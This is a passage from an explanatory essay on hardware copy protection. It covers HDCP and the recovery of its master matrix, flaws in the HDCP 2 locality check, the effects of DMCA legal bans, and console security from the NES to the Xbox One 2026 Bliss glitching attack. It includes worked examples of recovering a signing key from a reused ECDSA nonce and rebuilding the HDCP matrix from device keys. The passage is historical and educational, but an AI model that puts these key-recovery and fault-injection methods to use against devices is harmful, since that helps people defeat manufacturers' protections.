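| Television | (3, 1) | (2×3 + 5×1, 5×3 + 3×1) = (11, 18) |

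The player combines its secret numbers with the television's public ones: 12×3 + 11×1 = 47. The television combines its own secret numbers with the player's public ones: 11×1 + 18×2 = 47. Someone monitoring the cable sees only the public numbers, (1, 2) and (3, 1), which do not reveal the 47.

Suppose someone opens both devices and reads out their secret vectors. He does not know the matrix, so he calls its top row *a*, *b* and its bottom row *b*, *c*. He gets two equations from the player, *a* + 2*b* = 12 and *b* + 2*c* = 11, and one from the television, 3*a* + *b* = 11. The only solution is *a* = 2, *b* = 5, *c* = 3, which is the licensor's matrix. He can now make up any public vector and calculate the matching secret vector. For (2, 5), the secret vector is (29, 25). If he connects a device with those vectors to the player, both sides calculate 79, and the player accepts the device.

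In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that two devices are enough to reveal a 2 × 2 matrix, and forty are enough for the real one if their public vectors are sufficiently independent of one another. In the team's simulations, 40 random devices met this condition 30% of the time, 44 devices 94% of the time, and 50 devices nearly always. Devices give out their public vectors freely, so an attacker could check the set before opening any of them. After opening them, the attacker would need only seconds on a desktop computer to find the matrix.

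An attacker could get the forty secret vectors by taking devices apart or studying playback programs. He could also become a licensee and buy them, as manufacturers could get 10,000 pairs of vectors for $16,000, or $1.60 a pair. Crosby and colleagues remarked that the licensor was in effect selling a large part of its master secret to every customer. HDCP had a revocation list, but anyone who had the matrix could get around it by creating new devices that were not on the list. The designers had wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates, which ruled out the standard methods of the time.

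The studios kept HDCP anyway. About five years after the 2001 paper, Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* found no sign that the paper had changed Hollywood's plans. In September 2010 someone posted the master key online, and an Intel spokesman confirmed that it worked, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. Intel believed that someone had worked out the key from devices, as the 2001 paper had predicted, rather than leaked it from inside the company.

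The release of the master key compromised every HDCP 1 device at once, but ordinary viewers barely noticed. According to a commentary quoted in Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, DeCSS was software anyone could download, whereas HDCP needed special hardware, so the likely beneficiaries were makers of black-market video cards. Pirates also had less reason to copy video from the cable when they could decrypt the disc. Digital Content Protection continued to license HDCP. In December 2023, thirteen years after the master key became public, it sent manufacturers its *Notice of HDCP 2.x Device Key Fee Increase* (2023), and a companion notice raised the price of HDCP 1 keys too.

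### A seven-millisecond limit

HDCP 2, first published in 2008, replaced the matrix with standard encryption and gave each receiver its own certificate. It also added a locality check, meant to stop people from sending protected video to a distant screen over the internet. The check works much like the ping that would verify a chip's location, with the player in place of the landmark server.

The player sends the television a random 64-bit number and starts a timer. The television combines the number with a key that the two have just agreed on and returns the result. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012) requires the correct answer to arrive within 7 milliseconds, but allows the player up to 1,024 attempts, each with a new random number. The repeats help a television on a busy home network pass eventually, but they do not extend the maximum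 distance.

With the distance formula for chip pings and light moving through fibre at 200 kilometres a millisecond, the limit allows

200 × 7 / 2 = 700 kilometres

At the speed of light in a vacuum, a 7-millisecond round trip allows a distance of 1,050 kilometres. A player in London could therefore pass the check with a television in Edinburgh, about 530 kilometres away, if the connection were fast enough. *Enabling Faster, More Secure Content with HDCP 2.x* (Lee, 2021) gives a limit of 20 milliseconds for HDCP 2.3 over HDMI cables, which allows 2,000 kilometres in fibre. Real internet connections take detours and add delays, so the practical range is shorter, but both limits are still far too loose to keep a film inside one house. A signal needs only 0.0001 milliseconds to go down a ten-metre cable and back, so nearly all of the 7 milliseconds is an allowance for slow electronics and home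 networks.

Timing is a poor way to distinguish neighboring houses, but the same 7-millisecond limit could distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China.

*Reposted* (Cryptography Engineering, August 2012), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes two flaws in HDCP 2.1. One came from an option for slow devices in the locality check, which requires a television to answer the player within a time limit. Some televisions could not calculate the answer in time, so HDCP offered a second version of the check, in which the television calculates the answer and reports that it is ready before the timer starts. The player then sends half of the answer, and the television has 7 milliseconds to return the other half. The devices agreed on a version by exchanging messages that were not protected against tampering.

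An attacker between the player and the television could therefore make the player use the slow version and the television use the ordinary one. Green imagined a player in New York and a television in China. The television would return the whole answer straight away, and the player would not start its timer until the answer had crossed the Pacific. The attacker, close to the player, would then supply the missing half on time. Green noted that the trick might not always work, since some televisions supported only the slow version. Alon Ziv, of the security company Discretix, had found the flaw earlier.

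The other flaw was worse because it exposed the key that a television shared with a player. To save time on later connections, the television encrypted this key and gave the player the encrypted copy to store. The encryption depended on a random number that only the player chose, and anyone could pose as a player. An impostor who reused an old number could get the television to decrypt the key. With the key, the impostor could pass the locality check from beside the player, however far away the screen was. Martin Kaiser confirmed the weakness on a Samsung television and a Samsung phone.

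Green temporarily took his post down so that manufacturers could respond, and Digital Content Protection issued version 2.2, dated 20 August 2012. He reposted the article on 27 August. Both repairs were small. The encryption now also uses a random number chosen by the television, and the slow version of the check calculates its answer from the random number written twice, so an answer from one version fails in the other. New players also refuse to use the slow version with televisions built to the older specification. According to Cryptography Engineering, the changes appeared to fix the flaws, "at least in new devices".

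The specification changed again in July 2021, when the licensor required another update to the locality check in players and other transmitters within 18 months, according to *Why Large, High-Res Displays Need HDCP 2.3* (Neustadter, 2022).

### What legal bans achieved

The studios could also sue under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998. It bans breaking the technical protection on copyrighted works and separately bans supplying tools for doing so. In 2000 a federal court in New York ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop posting DeCSS and linking to copies of it. An appeals court upheld the order the next year, but copies remained easy to find. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen under Norway's own law, and two courts acquitted him in 2003.

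The ban worked better against companies that sold tools openly. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software in American shops, closed in 2004 after losing in court. SlySoft lasted longer because it was based in Antigua. It shut down in 2016, but a successor called RedFox soon took over its product. When the HDCP master key appeared, Intel threatened to sue anyone who used it to build an unlicensed device. The threat had some force because Intel could find and sue the manufacturer of such a device.

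Legal threats could not make a published key secret again. In 2007 the AACS licensor sent takedown notices to websites that displayed the processing key, a number short enough to fit on one line. Administrators at Digg, a news-sharing site, and Wikipedia tried to remove it, but users kept posting it and both sites eventually let it stay. On 23 May someone posted the next processing key in a comment on Freedom to Tinker.

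American law allows some people to break disc encryption. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, and film professors and later documentary makers won permission to copy short clips. The exemptions don't cover the sale of decryption tools, so no American company may legally sell a professor the program he needs, even though he may legally use it to decrypt a DVD.

The DMCA also discouraged research into flaws. Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer, said in 2001 that he had found weaknesses in HDCP but would not publish them because of the Act. In a personal statement accompanying his team's paper, Scott Crosby wrote that he did "not want to be smited by angry gods" and did not expect to analyse any more such schemes while the Act remained in its current form. The flaw in HDCP still became public in 2001, when Crosby's team and Keith Irwin, who had found it independently,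 both published it.

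## Game consoles from the NES to the Switch

A disc player had to keep a key secret from its owner, and a games console also has to block unauthorized software. Console makers often sell the machine below cost and earn the money back from royalties on games. An owner who runs copied games, or uses the console as a cheap computer, benefits from the subsidy without generating those royalties.

The Atari 2600, released in 1977, had no check on cartridges, so any that fit would run. When some of Atari's engineers left to found Activision and sell their own games for the console, Atari's only recourse was to sue. Nintendo tried to avoid the same problem.

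### A matching chip in every cartridge

The Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), which reached America in 1985, contained a small processor called the 10NES, as did every licensed cartridge. *Breaking the console*, Prado's history of console security, explains that when the player switched the console on, both chips began generating the same sequence of seemingly random bits, and the console's chip compared the cartridge's output with its own. If the two differed, the console's chip reset the console once a second and the screen blinked. Nintendo used different versions of the chip in different regions, so the same check also blocked foreign cartridges.

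The 10NES had no secret key. Both chips ran the same program, so anyone who learned the program could build a chip that passed. Atari Games, which sold unlicensed NES cartridges under the name Tengen, got a copy of the program from the US Copyright Office by falsely claiming to need it for a lawsuit. In 1992 an appeals court upheld an order barring the company from using the program.

Other companies defeated the console's chip without learning its program. Their cartridges sent it a voltage spike, which stalled it before it could reset the machine. This was an early form of fault injection, or glitching, which means disturbing a chip's power or timing so that it skips or garbles an instruction. Owners also found they could disable the chip by cutting one of its pins. These methods worked because the 10NES controlled only the reset signal, and the processor that ran the game never examined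 it. Nintendo made the chip harder to clone for the Super Nintendo and the Nintendo 64 but kept the same basic design. It left the chip out of a cheaper NES released in 1993.

### PlayStation discs and modchips

Sony's PlayStation, released in 1994, used CD-ROMs, which people would soon be able to copy at home. Sony pressed a signal into a slight wobble in the track near the centre of each disc, where ordinary CD writers could not reproduce it. The drive checked for this signal before the console started a game. The signal also varied by region, so a Japanese disc failed in a European console just as a copy did.

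Dozens of modchips appeared within a year of the launch, according to Prado. A modchip is a small circuit added to a device to defeat one of its checks. The typical PlayStation modchip was a cheap microcontroller, attached with a few wires, that sent the expected signal no matter which disc was in the drive. Some owners avoided soldering by starting a genuine disc and swapping in a copy once the check had finished. Sony used the same signal for copy protection and region locking, so one modchip defeated both, and people who imported legal games bought the same product as people who copied games.

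Some later games checked for a modchip and refused to run if they found one, and modchip makers responded with versions that stopped sending their signal after the first check. Sony also sued an Australian installer, Eddy Stevens, and lost in the country's High Court in 2005. The court held that the PlayStation's check did not qualify for legal protection because it did not stop anyone from copying a disc.

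The design had the same weakness as the NES, because once the drive had accepted a disc, the processor ran whatever was on it. The PlayStation 2, the Sega Saturn and the Nintendo GameCube also relied mainly on the disc for copy protection. Sega's Dreamcast used a high-capacity disc that home equipment could not write, but it also accepted enhanced music CDs that could start programs. Hobbyists used this feature to run games from ordinary recordable CDs, and Sega removed it from the last Dreamcasts it made.

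### The first Xbox and its exposed secret

Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, added code signing to the disc check. Its start-up sequence began in a 512-byte boot ROM, which also held the secret key for decrypting the next program. The safest place for the boot ROM was inside the processor, but that would have required an expensive custom part, so Microsoft put it in a neighbouring support chip. Every time the console started, the boot code and the key crossed the circuit board unencrypted. According to Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor's *SoK*, a peer-reviewed 2025 survey of attacks on circuit boards, Microsoft assumed that the connection was too fast for amateurs to record.

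In *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, Huang (2002) describes how he recorded the Xbox's secret key as a doctoral student at MIT. Opening the support chip would have taken an electron microscope, and a commercial analyser for the type of connection that carried the key cost more than $25,000. Instead he designed his own equipment in three weeks of spare time, for around $50 a board. Every Xbox contained the same key, so finding it in one console exposed it in all of them, which is known as a class break. Huang concluded that if a company puts its secrets in its hardware, users "will eventually–and perhaps quickly–know your secrets".

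The leak would have mattered less if the boot ROM had reliably detected changes to the next program. It decrypted the program and looked for a known number near the end. With some ciphers, altering one byte garbles everything that follows, so a correct number at the end shows that nobody has changed the program. But Microsoft had switched to RC4, which decrypts each byte separately, so anyone with the key could rewrite the program, leave the number unchanged and pass the check. A signature check would have needed a larger boot ROM.

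Microsoft scrapped thousands of support chips and issued a new version with a different key and an additional check. The new key crossed the circuit board as the old one had. The additional check used an algorithm called TEA, which gives the same result when someone flips certain pairs of bits. Cryptography textbooks already described this weakness.

Some hackers did not want to publish anything that depended on Microsoft's key, for fear of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, so they looked for flaws that did not require it. One flaw was in how the boot ROM tried to stop the console if its check failed. It ran past the last address in memory, which makes an AMD processor halt. Microsoft had replaced AMD with Intel during development, and evidently nobody had repeated the test on the new processor. Intel's processor continued from address zero, where an attacker could have put his own program.

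Hackers also took over the Xbox through saved games. Xbox games ran with full control of the machine, so hackers needed only a mistake in how one game read its saved files. They then exploited a similar mistake in the Xbox's menu program to make the hack permanent. Microsoft fixed the menu and revoked the old version, then revoked a second program with the same flaw. A third flawed program was on the discs of games that used Microsoft's online service, and Microsoft could not revoke it without breaking those games.

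### The Xbox 360

Microsoft corrected most of these mistakes in the Xbox 360 of 2005. It put the boot ROM inside a custom processor, gave each console its own key, and encrypted sensitive parts of the memory. A small supervising program called a hypervisor checked signatures before it let code run. Some updates also permanently blew microscopic fuses in the processor so that the owner could not return to older, flawed software.

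The hypervisor itself had a flaw, which hackers first exploited through a game based on the film *King Kong*. Microsoft fixed it with an update, so attackers looked for a way past the fuses to restore the old version. To approve a version, the console compared a stored code with one it had calculated from its own secret key. The comparison went byte by byte and stopped at the first difference, so a guess with a correct first byte took slightly longer to fail. An attacker could therefore find the code one byte at a time. For a 16-byte code, this takes at most

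16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses

instead of up to 2^128, a number with 39 digits. A microcontroller attached to the console could finish the job within a day.

In 2011 hackers introduced the Reset Glitch Hack for the Xbox 360, in which a modchip sent the processor a reset pulse too short to complete a reset. If the pulse came while the console was comparing an altered program's fingerprint with the expected one, the comparison returned zero, which the boot program treated as a match, and the altered program ran. Microsoft added random delays and repeated checks to the boot software, but hackers found ways to restore an older version. Microsoft also removed electrical contacts that the modchips relied on, but hackers found others. The last version of the circuit board stopped the attack by combining the software changes with better filtering of the reset signal inside the processor.

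The processor could check a game's signature but could not tell whether the disc was an original or a copy, so it relied on the disc drive, which Microsoft bought from several suppliers. One early model stored its key unencrypted and accepted replacement software without checking who had written it. Hackers modified the drive's software so that it approved copied discs. When Microsoft wired one drive so that nobody could overwrite its software, companies sold kits to help owners drill into the chip and cut the wire. A console with a modified drive could play copied games but could not run Linux or other unsigned programs, since the processor still checked signatures.

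### Mistakes or tampering

Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and sorted them by cause into six categories. Five are failures that a designer could have avoided, such as not checking stored code or letting a secret leave a chip unencrypted. The sixth covers attacks that no cryptographic design could stop. Nearly all the Xbox and Xbox 360 modchips exploited avoidable failures.

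Many engineers cite modchips to justify sensors that detect changes to a circuit board, such as an extra component or a slight difference in electrical resistance. Harrison and colleagues argue that proper signature checks would have defeated most modchips even without sensors to detect them. A device that alters a program on its way to the processor achieves nothing if the processor then checks the program's signature and rejects it, however small or well hidden the device is.

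The argument is strong for the first Xbox, where Microsoft chose an unsuitable cipher, replaced it with an unsuitable check, and never tested a vital assumption on the final processor. It is weaker for the Reset Glitch Hack. Harrison and colleagues count that attack as a failure to check stored code, but the check existed and would have worked on an undisturbed processor. Calling this an implementation mistake assumes that designers should anticipate physical interference, which is reasonable but makes the category very broad.

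Harrison and colleagues also treat the inside of a chip as safe for most purposes. Features on a circuit board are 100 to a million times larger than those on a chip, so an attacker who has to open the chip needs far more expensive equipment. They accept that a state could afford this equipment, and that critical systems therefore also need protection inside the chip. Their statement that the latest consoles had no known modchip flaws is out of date, since a researcher presented a glitching attack on the original Xbox One's boot ROM in 2026.

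If mistakes caused most of the failures, a more careful company could do better than the early record suggests. But even a company as large as Sony made an elementary mistake in the most important part of the PlayStation 3's security.

### The PlayStation 3's repeated number

The PlayStation 3, released in 2006, had signed programs, a hypervisor and a protected area of the processor that handled its keys. But the hypervisor did not check whether the operating system and games were running approved code. In 2010 a USB device called PSJailbreak took over the operating system, which let people run copied games from the hard drive. Sony fixed the flaw, but people then reinstalled the old software using a service tool meant only for repair centres. Every console contained the secret that activated the tool, and hackers had extracted it.

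In December 2010, at the Chaos Communication Congress in Berlin, a group called fail0verflow explained a far worse failure. Its slides, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), show how to calculate Sony's private signing keys from its published signatures.

Sony used a standard method called ECDSA. The signer has a private key, *d*, and a program to sign. The signer reduces the program to a number, *z*, and chooses a fresh random number, *k*. From *k* the signer calculates another number, *r*, by a step that nobody knows how to reverse. The signature consists of *r* and *s*, where

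s = (z + r·d) / k mod n

Here *n* is a large public prime number, and "mod *n*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Dividing by *k* in this arithmetic means multiplying by the number whose product with *k* leaves a remainder of 1.

Anyone who has the signed program knows *z*, *r*, *s* and *n*. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *d*, which has no single solution. A second signature normally adds another equation but also another unknown, because its *k* is different. Sony used the same *k* every time. Since *r* depends only on *k*, it stayed the same as well, so two signatures give two equations with the same two unknowns:

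s₁ = (z₁ + r·d) / k mod n

s₂ = (z₂ + r·d) / k mod n

Subtracting one from the other removes *r·d*, and with it the private key:

s₁ − s₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / k mod n

This gives *k*, and putting *k* back into the first equation gives *d*:

k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂) mod n

d = (s₁·k − z₁) / r mod n

Small numbers make this easy to check. Let *n* be 101, the private key *d* 42, the repeated number *k* 17, and *r* 35. Two programs have *z* values of 10 and 60. For both signatures, *r·d* is 35 × 42 = 1,470, which leaves a remainder of 56 when divided by 101. When working with remainders after division by 101, dividing by 17 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 17 × 6 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1.

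- The first signature is (10 + 56) × 6 = 396, which leaves 93.
- The second signature is (60 + 56) × 6 = 696, which leaves 90.

An attacker sees only 101, 35, the two *z* values and the two signatures. He subtracts the signatures to get 93 − 90 = 3, and the *z* values to get 10 − 60 = −50, which is the same as 51 in this arithmetic. So *k* is 51 / 3 = 17. He then multiplies 93 × 17 to get 1,581, which leaves 66 when divided by 101, and subtracts 10 to get 56. Dividing by 35 is the same as multiplying by 26, because 35 × 26 = 910, which leaves 1. So *d* is 56 × 26 = 1,456, which leaves 42, the private key.

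The actual numbers have dozens of digits, but the calculation is the same and takes a computer almost no time. The group found the signing keys without opening a chip, although it had to break into part of the console's software to read the signatures and the matching public numbers. A signature made with a recovered key is as valid as one from Sony, so the console cannot tell them apart.

At that point the group could sign the operating system and software packages but not yet games or the hypervisor, according to a transcript of the talk *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (Chaos Communication Congress, 2010). The transcript later became a court exhibit. Soon after the talk, George Hotz, an American hacker, published a signing key for a program near the start of the boot sequence. Sony sued him, and they settled.

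Sony had planned for some failures by making programs replaceable and revocable, but the protection was weakest at the start of the sequence, as the group's slides show:

| Program | Could Sony update it? | Could Sony revoke old versions? |
|---|---|---|
| The two earliest loaders | No | No |
| The hypervisor and the loaders for the hypervisor and operating system | Yes | No |
| The operating system, game loader and games | Yes | Yes |

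This table follows Sony's specification, but the console was less secure in practice. It loaded and ran the early programs, then read them a second time to check that they were current. Someone who controlled the storage could supply an old version the first time and the current one the second time. An attacker could also replace the list of revoked programs with an older one, so the group considered revocation useless.

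Replacing the keys was also difficult because the earliest loaders contained the public keys for checking signatures, and Sony could not change them in consoles that people already owned. Any new system also had to accept the games already on sale. An update in March 2011 moved important programs behind a loader whose keys had not leaked, but those keys appeared online in October 2012. Sony corrected the loader in later consoles.

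### Flaws that no update could reach

Nintendo had a similar problem with the Wii, released in 2006. A program early in the Wii's boot sequence compared fingerprints incorrectly, and Nintendo could fix it only in new consoles, not through software updates. In 2010 fail0verflow estimated that about 30 million of the 73 million Wiis sold had the flaw. Nintendo had issued nine software updates by then, mostly to close other holes.

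The Nintendo Switch, released in 2017, had a flaw in its boot ROM. Its Nvidia Tegra X1 chip has a recovery mode that lets a computer send it a program over USB. The boot ROM was supposed to check the program's signature, but it did not properly limit how much data it copied into memory beforehand. Too much data overwrote the instructions for what to do next, so an attacker's program could run before the check. The attack required only a USB connection and a piece of wire. Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched group disclosed the flaw, now listed as CVE-2018-6242, in April 2018.

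Nintendo had sold almost 18 million Switches by the end of March 2018, and it could not correct the boot ROM in any of them. Updating later software would not have helped, because every later check depends on the boot ROM. The chip had a small area for corrections, but only the factory could write to it. Nintendo used it to protect new consoles and later moved to a revised chip. Other devices with Tegra chips of that period had the same flaw, because Nvidia supplied the boot ROM.

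Software flaws in Sony's PlayStation 4 were easier to repair. Hackers took over the console through its web browser and network software, but nobody has publicly documented a break of its hardware root of trust, so Sony could fix those flaws with updates. Owners could refuse an update, but then new games might not run and they could not connect to the online service. Many therefore installed updates that restricted what they could do.

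The PlayStation 5 may be a more serious case, though the evidence is thin. At the end of 2025 someone published what several technology sites described as the console's boot ROM keys. TechSpot, which called the leak "alleged", and HotHardware's *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* both drew on the same site, The CyberSec Guru. Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* reported that the keys did not allow an immediate jailbreak, but that researchers thought Sony could not simply patch existing consoles.

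Keys that decrypt the console's boot program let people read it and search for mistakes. To run a modified version, they would still need Sony's private signing key or a flaw in the signature check. If the keys are genuine, they make such a flaw easier to find, but HotHardware's claim that the console had "essentially been cracked" goes too far.

### Bans from online services

Console makers could not repair every machine, but they could block hacked ones from their servers. A PlayStation 4 owner who runs unsigned software loses access to the PlayStation Network, and Prado thinks this loss outweighs the benefits of running such software for people who value online play. In November 2009 Microsoft banned many modified Xbox 360s from Xbox Live. Press estimates ranged from 600,000 to a million, but Microsoft did not confirm a figure. After the PlayStation 3's keys became public, Sony warned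 owners that it would permanently cut off anyone who used unauthorised software.

A banned console can still play copied games offline, so its owner loses only what the server provides. Someone who never plays online loses nothing, and someone with enough money can keep one console for online games and another for copied ones. Nobody seems to have measured how many people bans discouraged.

The server also has to recognise the console. Each Xbox 360 had its own identity key, but an owner who had taken over the processor could read that key. Banned owners began buying keys from unbanned consoles, which let their machines connect under those consoles' identities. Once Microsoft noticed, it could ban those keys too, and the owner would have to buy another.

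Nintendo also gave every Switch cartridge a unique certificate, which the console presents during online play. If the same certificate appears on two consoles at once, at least one of them probably has a copy. The server can detect this even if both consoles appear to behave normally, but it cannot identify which player has the original. In June 2025 a buyer of second-hand Switch games reported that Nintendo had banned his new Switch 2, apparently because a previous owner had copied the cartridges. Nintendo restored his access after he showed proof of purchase.

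## The Xbox One, which held for twelve years

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013, and nobody publicly took control of its hardware until March 2026. Hackers had broken both earlier Xboxes while Microsoft was still selling them, so the Xbox One is the strongest evidence that a hardware lock can last. The evidence is weaker than the twelve years suggest, because hobbyists copied games off the console in 2024 and many hackers had little reason to attack it.

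### The owner as the attacker

Tony Chen explained the design at two conferences in October 2019. He is an engineer who began working on Xbox security in 2011, according to his Microsoft biography, *Tony Chen*. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) observed that hackers had modified every earlier console to run copied games, and claimed that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 were the first to prevent this. The claim was already doubtful for the PlayStation 4, because the group fail0verflow had broken into its operating system by 2017, as they described in *The First PS4 Kernel Exploit*.

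3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's notes, sets out Chen's threat model, the designers' assumptions about who would attack and how. Security on a PC normally protects the owner from outsiders, but the Xbox One's designers expected the owner to be the attacker. Chen's team therefore trusted only the inside of the main processor, which AMD built with features around 28 nanometres wide, too small for a hobbyist to alter at a sensible price. The team assumed that an attacker could read or replace anything in the flash storage, hard drive, disc drive or working memory, and had equipment attached to every pin on the circuit board. It did not try to stop someone with a chip manufacturer's laboratory tools.

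The team wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. An owner who saves $60 on each copied game would have to copy more than ten before he came out ahead. The target makes sense only as a price for each console, because owners share the cost of discovering an attack:

cost per owner = cost of discovery / number of owners + cost of repeating the attack

If discovering a hack costs $1 million and 100,000 owners use it, the discovery adds only $10 to each owner's cost. The design therefore had to avoid class breaks that were cheap to repeat.

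3mdeb adds that Chen described a group that bought several consoles, ground the chip away layer by layer and worked out where to drill. According to 3mdeb, the group succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with Chen's claim that nobody had cracked the console. But an attacker who has to drill into every chip pays nearly the full price each time, so such an attack could work and still cost more than $600.

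### Software that Microsoft could replace

The main chip contains a small security processor that starts before anything else and runs the boot ROM. The boot ROM holds about 64 kilobytes, compared with 512 bytes in the first Xbox, and roughly 19 kilobytes of it is code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. The extra space allowed a full signature check on the next program, using two different kinds of signature. Microsoft also expected fault injection, since glitches had defeated the Xbox 360. The boot ROM pauses for random lengths of time, which makes a glitch hard to aim, and isolates parts of its work to limit the damage from an error in any one part. Microsoft also disabled the outputs that engineers normally use to follow a chip as it starts.

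Microsoft could replace every program after the boot ROM with an update. It also arranged the keys so that a hacker who broke one version would not be able to decrypt the next. 3mdeb compares the arrangement with RIoT, another Microsoft design, in which each program in the start-up sequence receives a secret made from the previous program's secret and a fingerprint of the new program:

next secret = hash(current secret, fingerprint of next program)

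The hardware lets the security processor read the boot ROM's secret, *S*, only while the boot ROM is running. A hacker who takes over version 1 of the next program learns hash(*S*, version 1) and can decrypt whatever depends on it. He can't recover *S* from that hash, because nobody knows how to run a hash backwards. Microsoft then fixes the flaw in version 2 and encrypts later software with keys made from hash(*S*, version 2). The hacker can work out the fingerprint of version 2, but he can't calculate the new secret without *S*.

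The Xbox One's exact formula may differ, but Markus Gaasedelen, the researcher who broke the console in 2026, described the same effect in the abstract of his talk *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026). Breaking one version did not let anyone decrypt or run later updates and games. As with AACS, though, hackers keep whatever they have already decrypted.

The remaining layers limited what a successful hacker could do. The processor decrypts a game and re-encrypts it with a different key before putting it in working memory, so a device that records traffic between the chips gets nothing readable. A host system runs two others in separate virtual machines, which are software imitations of a computer, with one for menus and apps and the other for games. The system files are read-only and updates replace them whole, so restarting the console returns it to a state that Microsoft has approved.

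### The 2024 exploits

In July 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an exploit that gave owners of the Xbox One and its successors, the Xbox Series X and Series S, full control of the virtual machine that runs apps. One of the developers said it was not a jailbreak, according to De Meo, in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*. Microsoft already let owners run their own programs in that virtual machine through an official developer mode, and the exploit did not let anyone play copied games. A developer posting as landr0id also said it was not a proper hack, because it never reached the host, in crtasm's Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*.

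According to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024), Microsoft fixed the vulnerability with an update, and it withdrew and blocked the app that the exploit relied on.

That summer the hobbyists at Xbox One Research also published a method that did more harm to Microsoft's aims. A flaw in a commercial game let them reach other games on the console from inside it and copy them in decrypted form. The processor has to decrypt a game to run it, and the barriers between games were weaker than those around the host. Microsoft apparently tightened the system, and the group found another way in that worked on two later versions. Landr0id wrote that neither developer of Collateral Damage had expected decrypted games to be readable from there.

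The copies would not run on someone else's Xbox, which still checked signatures and licences. According to a commenter on Hacker News, enthusiasts used the copies to get the Xbox One edition of Minecraft running on a PC. Microsoft kept Xbox One games from being copied for a little under eleven years, and the console's software never let owners play copied games on it.

### The 2026 break

Gaasedelen presented his attack, Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in March 2026. He used fault injection, briefly collapsing the chip's supply voltage while the boot ROM was running. A commenter who summarised the talk in crtasm's thread wrote that the boot ROM's code contains no known bugs, so an attack had to target the electronics.

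The attack needs two faults in the same start-up. One prevents the security processor from setting up its memory protection, and the other makes it run the attacker's data as though it were a program. Each succeeds about once in a hundred tries, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so the chance of getting both is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

At one attempt per second, success would take just under three hours on average, but only with a setup that someone has already tuned. Gaasedelen had to build his own instruments to follow the chip's activity, and he restarted the console between 100,000 and several million times while he searched for the right timing. One Hacker News commenter, who claimed to have seen the effort up close, said it had taken years.

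The attack takes effect before the boot ROM has checked a signature or derived a key, so it gives the attacker the secret that the whole chain of keys depends on. The changing keys then no longer protect anything on that console. Microsoft cannot correct the boot ROM, so every console with the 2013 chip remains vulnerable. Because the same game discs work on every Xbox One, an attacker can also use a 2013 console to decrypt games that are played on later models, although those models will still refuse to run altered copies.

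Gaasedelen's attack does not work on the later Xbox One S or One X, according to Pure Xbox, which also notes that it takes several hardware modifications and is too difficult for an ordinary owner. Hacker News commenters who had watched the talk wrote that the chip in the first consoles already contained stronger protection against glitches, which might have stopped the attack, but Microsoft had not finished testing it and turned it on only in later production. The One X also divided the security work between two processor cores. The commenters add that Gaasedelen thought a further glitch might disable the protection on later models. Nobody has published such an attack, and that is the main evidence that the later models are secure.

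The consequences for Microsoft are small. It stopped making the Xbox One in 2020, according to a commenter in crtasm's thread, and its servers can still recognise a 2013 model even if they can no longer rely on what the console reports about its software. TechSpot reported speculation that someone might turn the attack into a modchip, and pointed out that archivists could use it to preserve games and system software. The price of a modchip would be the first real test of the $600 target, though few people now have a reason to buy one.

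### Three explanations for the long survival

The simplest explanation is that Microsoft did better engineering. The 2024 exploit is good evidence for this, because skilled people got far into the system without compromising the host. The boot ROM also forced Gaasedelen to cause two unlikely faults in one start-up, where the Xbox 360 had needed one. But the flaw he exploited was in the chip from the first day of sale, and voltage glitching was an old technique by then, since hackers had used related tricks on satellite television cards in the 1990s. So the console lasted twelve years because that is how long it took for someone to make the effort, and a well-funded team might have managed it much sooner.

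The developer mode may have reduced the number of people who wanted to make that effort. Console hacking often depends on hobbyists who want to run their own software, and pirates then reuse their discoveries. Microsoft gave hobbyists a legal way to run their software. For $20, an owner could switch a shop-bought console into developer mode and install homemade programs, including emulators that play games from older consoles, according to Input's *Microsoft almost killed one of Xbox's best features*. Retail games do not run in that mode, according to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*, so it was no use to pirates. A Hacker News commenter recalled a Microsoft developer saying in a talk that the company meant to separate hobbyists from pirates. Tsang's university lecture slides, *Requirements Framework for Video Game Console Security*, also suggest the mode as a compromise that may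 delay hacks.

Developer mode can explain only part of the Xbox One's record, because the console held for 28 months before the mode existed. Microsoft was still promising it in July 2014, according to *Microsoft reaffirms commitment to let retail Xbox One units to be used* (l33tdawg, 2014), and it arrived on 30 March 2016, when Xbox chief Phil Spencer announced it (SiliconANGLE, 2016). Those 28 months are evidence of good engineering, but only modest evidence, because the PlayStation 3 went nearly four years before PSJailbreak.

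The PlayStation 3 is a disputed case. Sony let owners install Linux on it until 2010, and a Hacker News commenter argued that this delayed the hacking. The commenter's account also suggests that Linux may have misdirected hackers more than it satisfied them. They attacked the console from inside Linux, but spent years on its strong hypervisor and overlooked the much weaker system that ran the games.

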